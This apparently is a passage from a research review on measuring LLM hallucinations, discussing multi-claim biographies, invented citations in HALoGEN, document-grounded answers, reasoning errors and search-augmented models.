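The premise that a reply makes a single claim fails for a biography of George Rankin, which may get his occupation right and his year of birth wrong. If a biography contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that it is entirely correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Counting any response with a falsehood as an error, as Kalai and colleagues suggest, gives an error rate of about 64%. HALoGEN's measure, the average share of unsupported claims, gives 5%.

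A long answer can also leave facts out. The model can omit Rankin's birthplace without declining to answer, whereas a PopQA question would be specifically about the birthplace. A researcher who counts only refusals will therefore miss much of a model's caution in long answers, and the claims in those answers are a selected sample.

Gold answers are harder to obtain too. Monperrus (2026) avoided this problem in *MonperrusBench* by asking 29 models about his own life, since he could check the answers better than anyone. But a test about only one person can't show whether models make more errors about lesser-known people.

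#### Invented citations

HALoGEN includes 1,780 requests for academic references that support a false claim, such as that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. The premise that there is a correct answer to recall fails here. There may be no genuine paper that supports the claim, so not knowing of one can't explain the hallucination. The model should say that it has no such reference, and an explanation has to account for why it supplies one anyway.

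Ordinary questions about publications are more like PopQA. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title, and none got the title or year right. A title is hard to guess, so almost every correct answer must come from memory. Such questions therefore separate knowledge from luck better than occupation questions do.

Checking citations is only a partial test. HALoGEN looks up whether the title exists, so it accepts a real paper that has nothing to do with the claim.

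#### Answers based on documents

A model given a document that contains the answer no longer has to recall the fact from training, and the effect of rarity can then reverse. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy was higher on rare facts than on common ones. They suggest that questions about rare facts are simpler when the text is provided. Hu and colleagues also found that supplying profiles nearly eliminated errors about scientists.

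Researchers often judge answers based on a document by their faithfulness to it rather than by their truth. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) counts even a true addition as a hallucination if the source doesn't support it. Learning to recognise false answers wouldn't teach a detector to flag such additions.

#### Reasoning in several steps

One recalled fact is not always enough for a correct answer, because some questions also require reasoning. The errors that Hu and colleagues' models made on pairs of scientists are an example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about a quarter as many errors with high thinking as with low, although its training was the same in both cases.

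Another set of 500 questions includes everything that matters in the prompt. Error rates on this set were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. A related example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car behind. The models surely encode the fact that a car wash requires a car, so a missing fact does not explain such errors.

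Counting letters is a similar case. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, counts letters reliably by spelling the word out. They attribute the miscounts to a model that is poor at the task, and treat them separately from errors about facts that no model could infer.

#### Models with search

A model that can search isn't limited to what it learned in training. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models three paragraphs from a simple Wikipedia search, and accuracy improved at every level of rarity, most on rare facts. The search engine found the right text somewhat less often for rare facts, so rarity still had a small effect.

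Search can also introduce new errors. If a search for George Rankin returns the British judge instead of the man in question, a model may repeat the judge's occupation from the source. Its hidden states might then look like those of a well-supported answer, since the model did have a source. A probe trained on closed-book errors may miss this kind of error.

When a search finds nothing useful, the model has to decide whether to answer, just as it does without search. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing in both cases. Findings about this decision are therefore more likely than any others from the comparison of short answers to apply to models with search, provided the researcher kept refusals separate from wrong answers.
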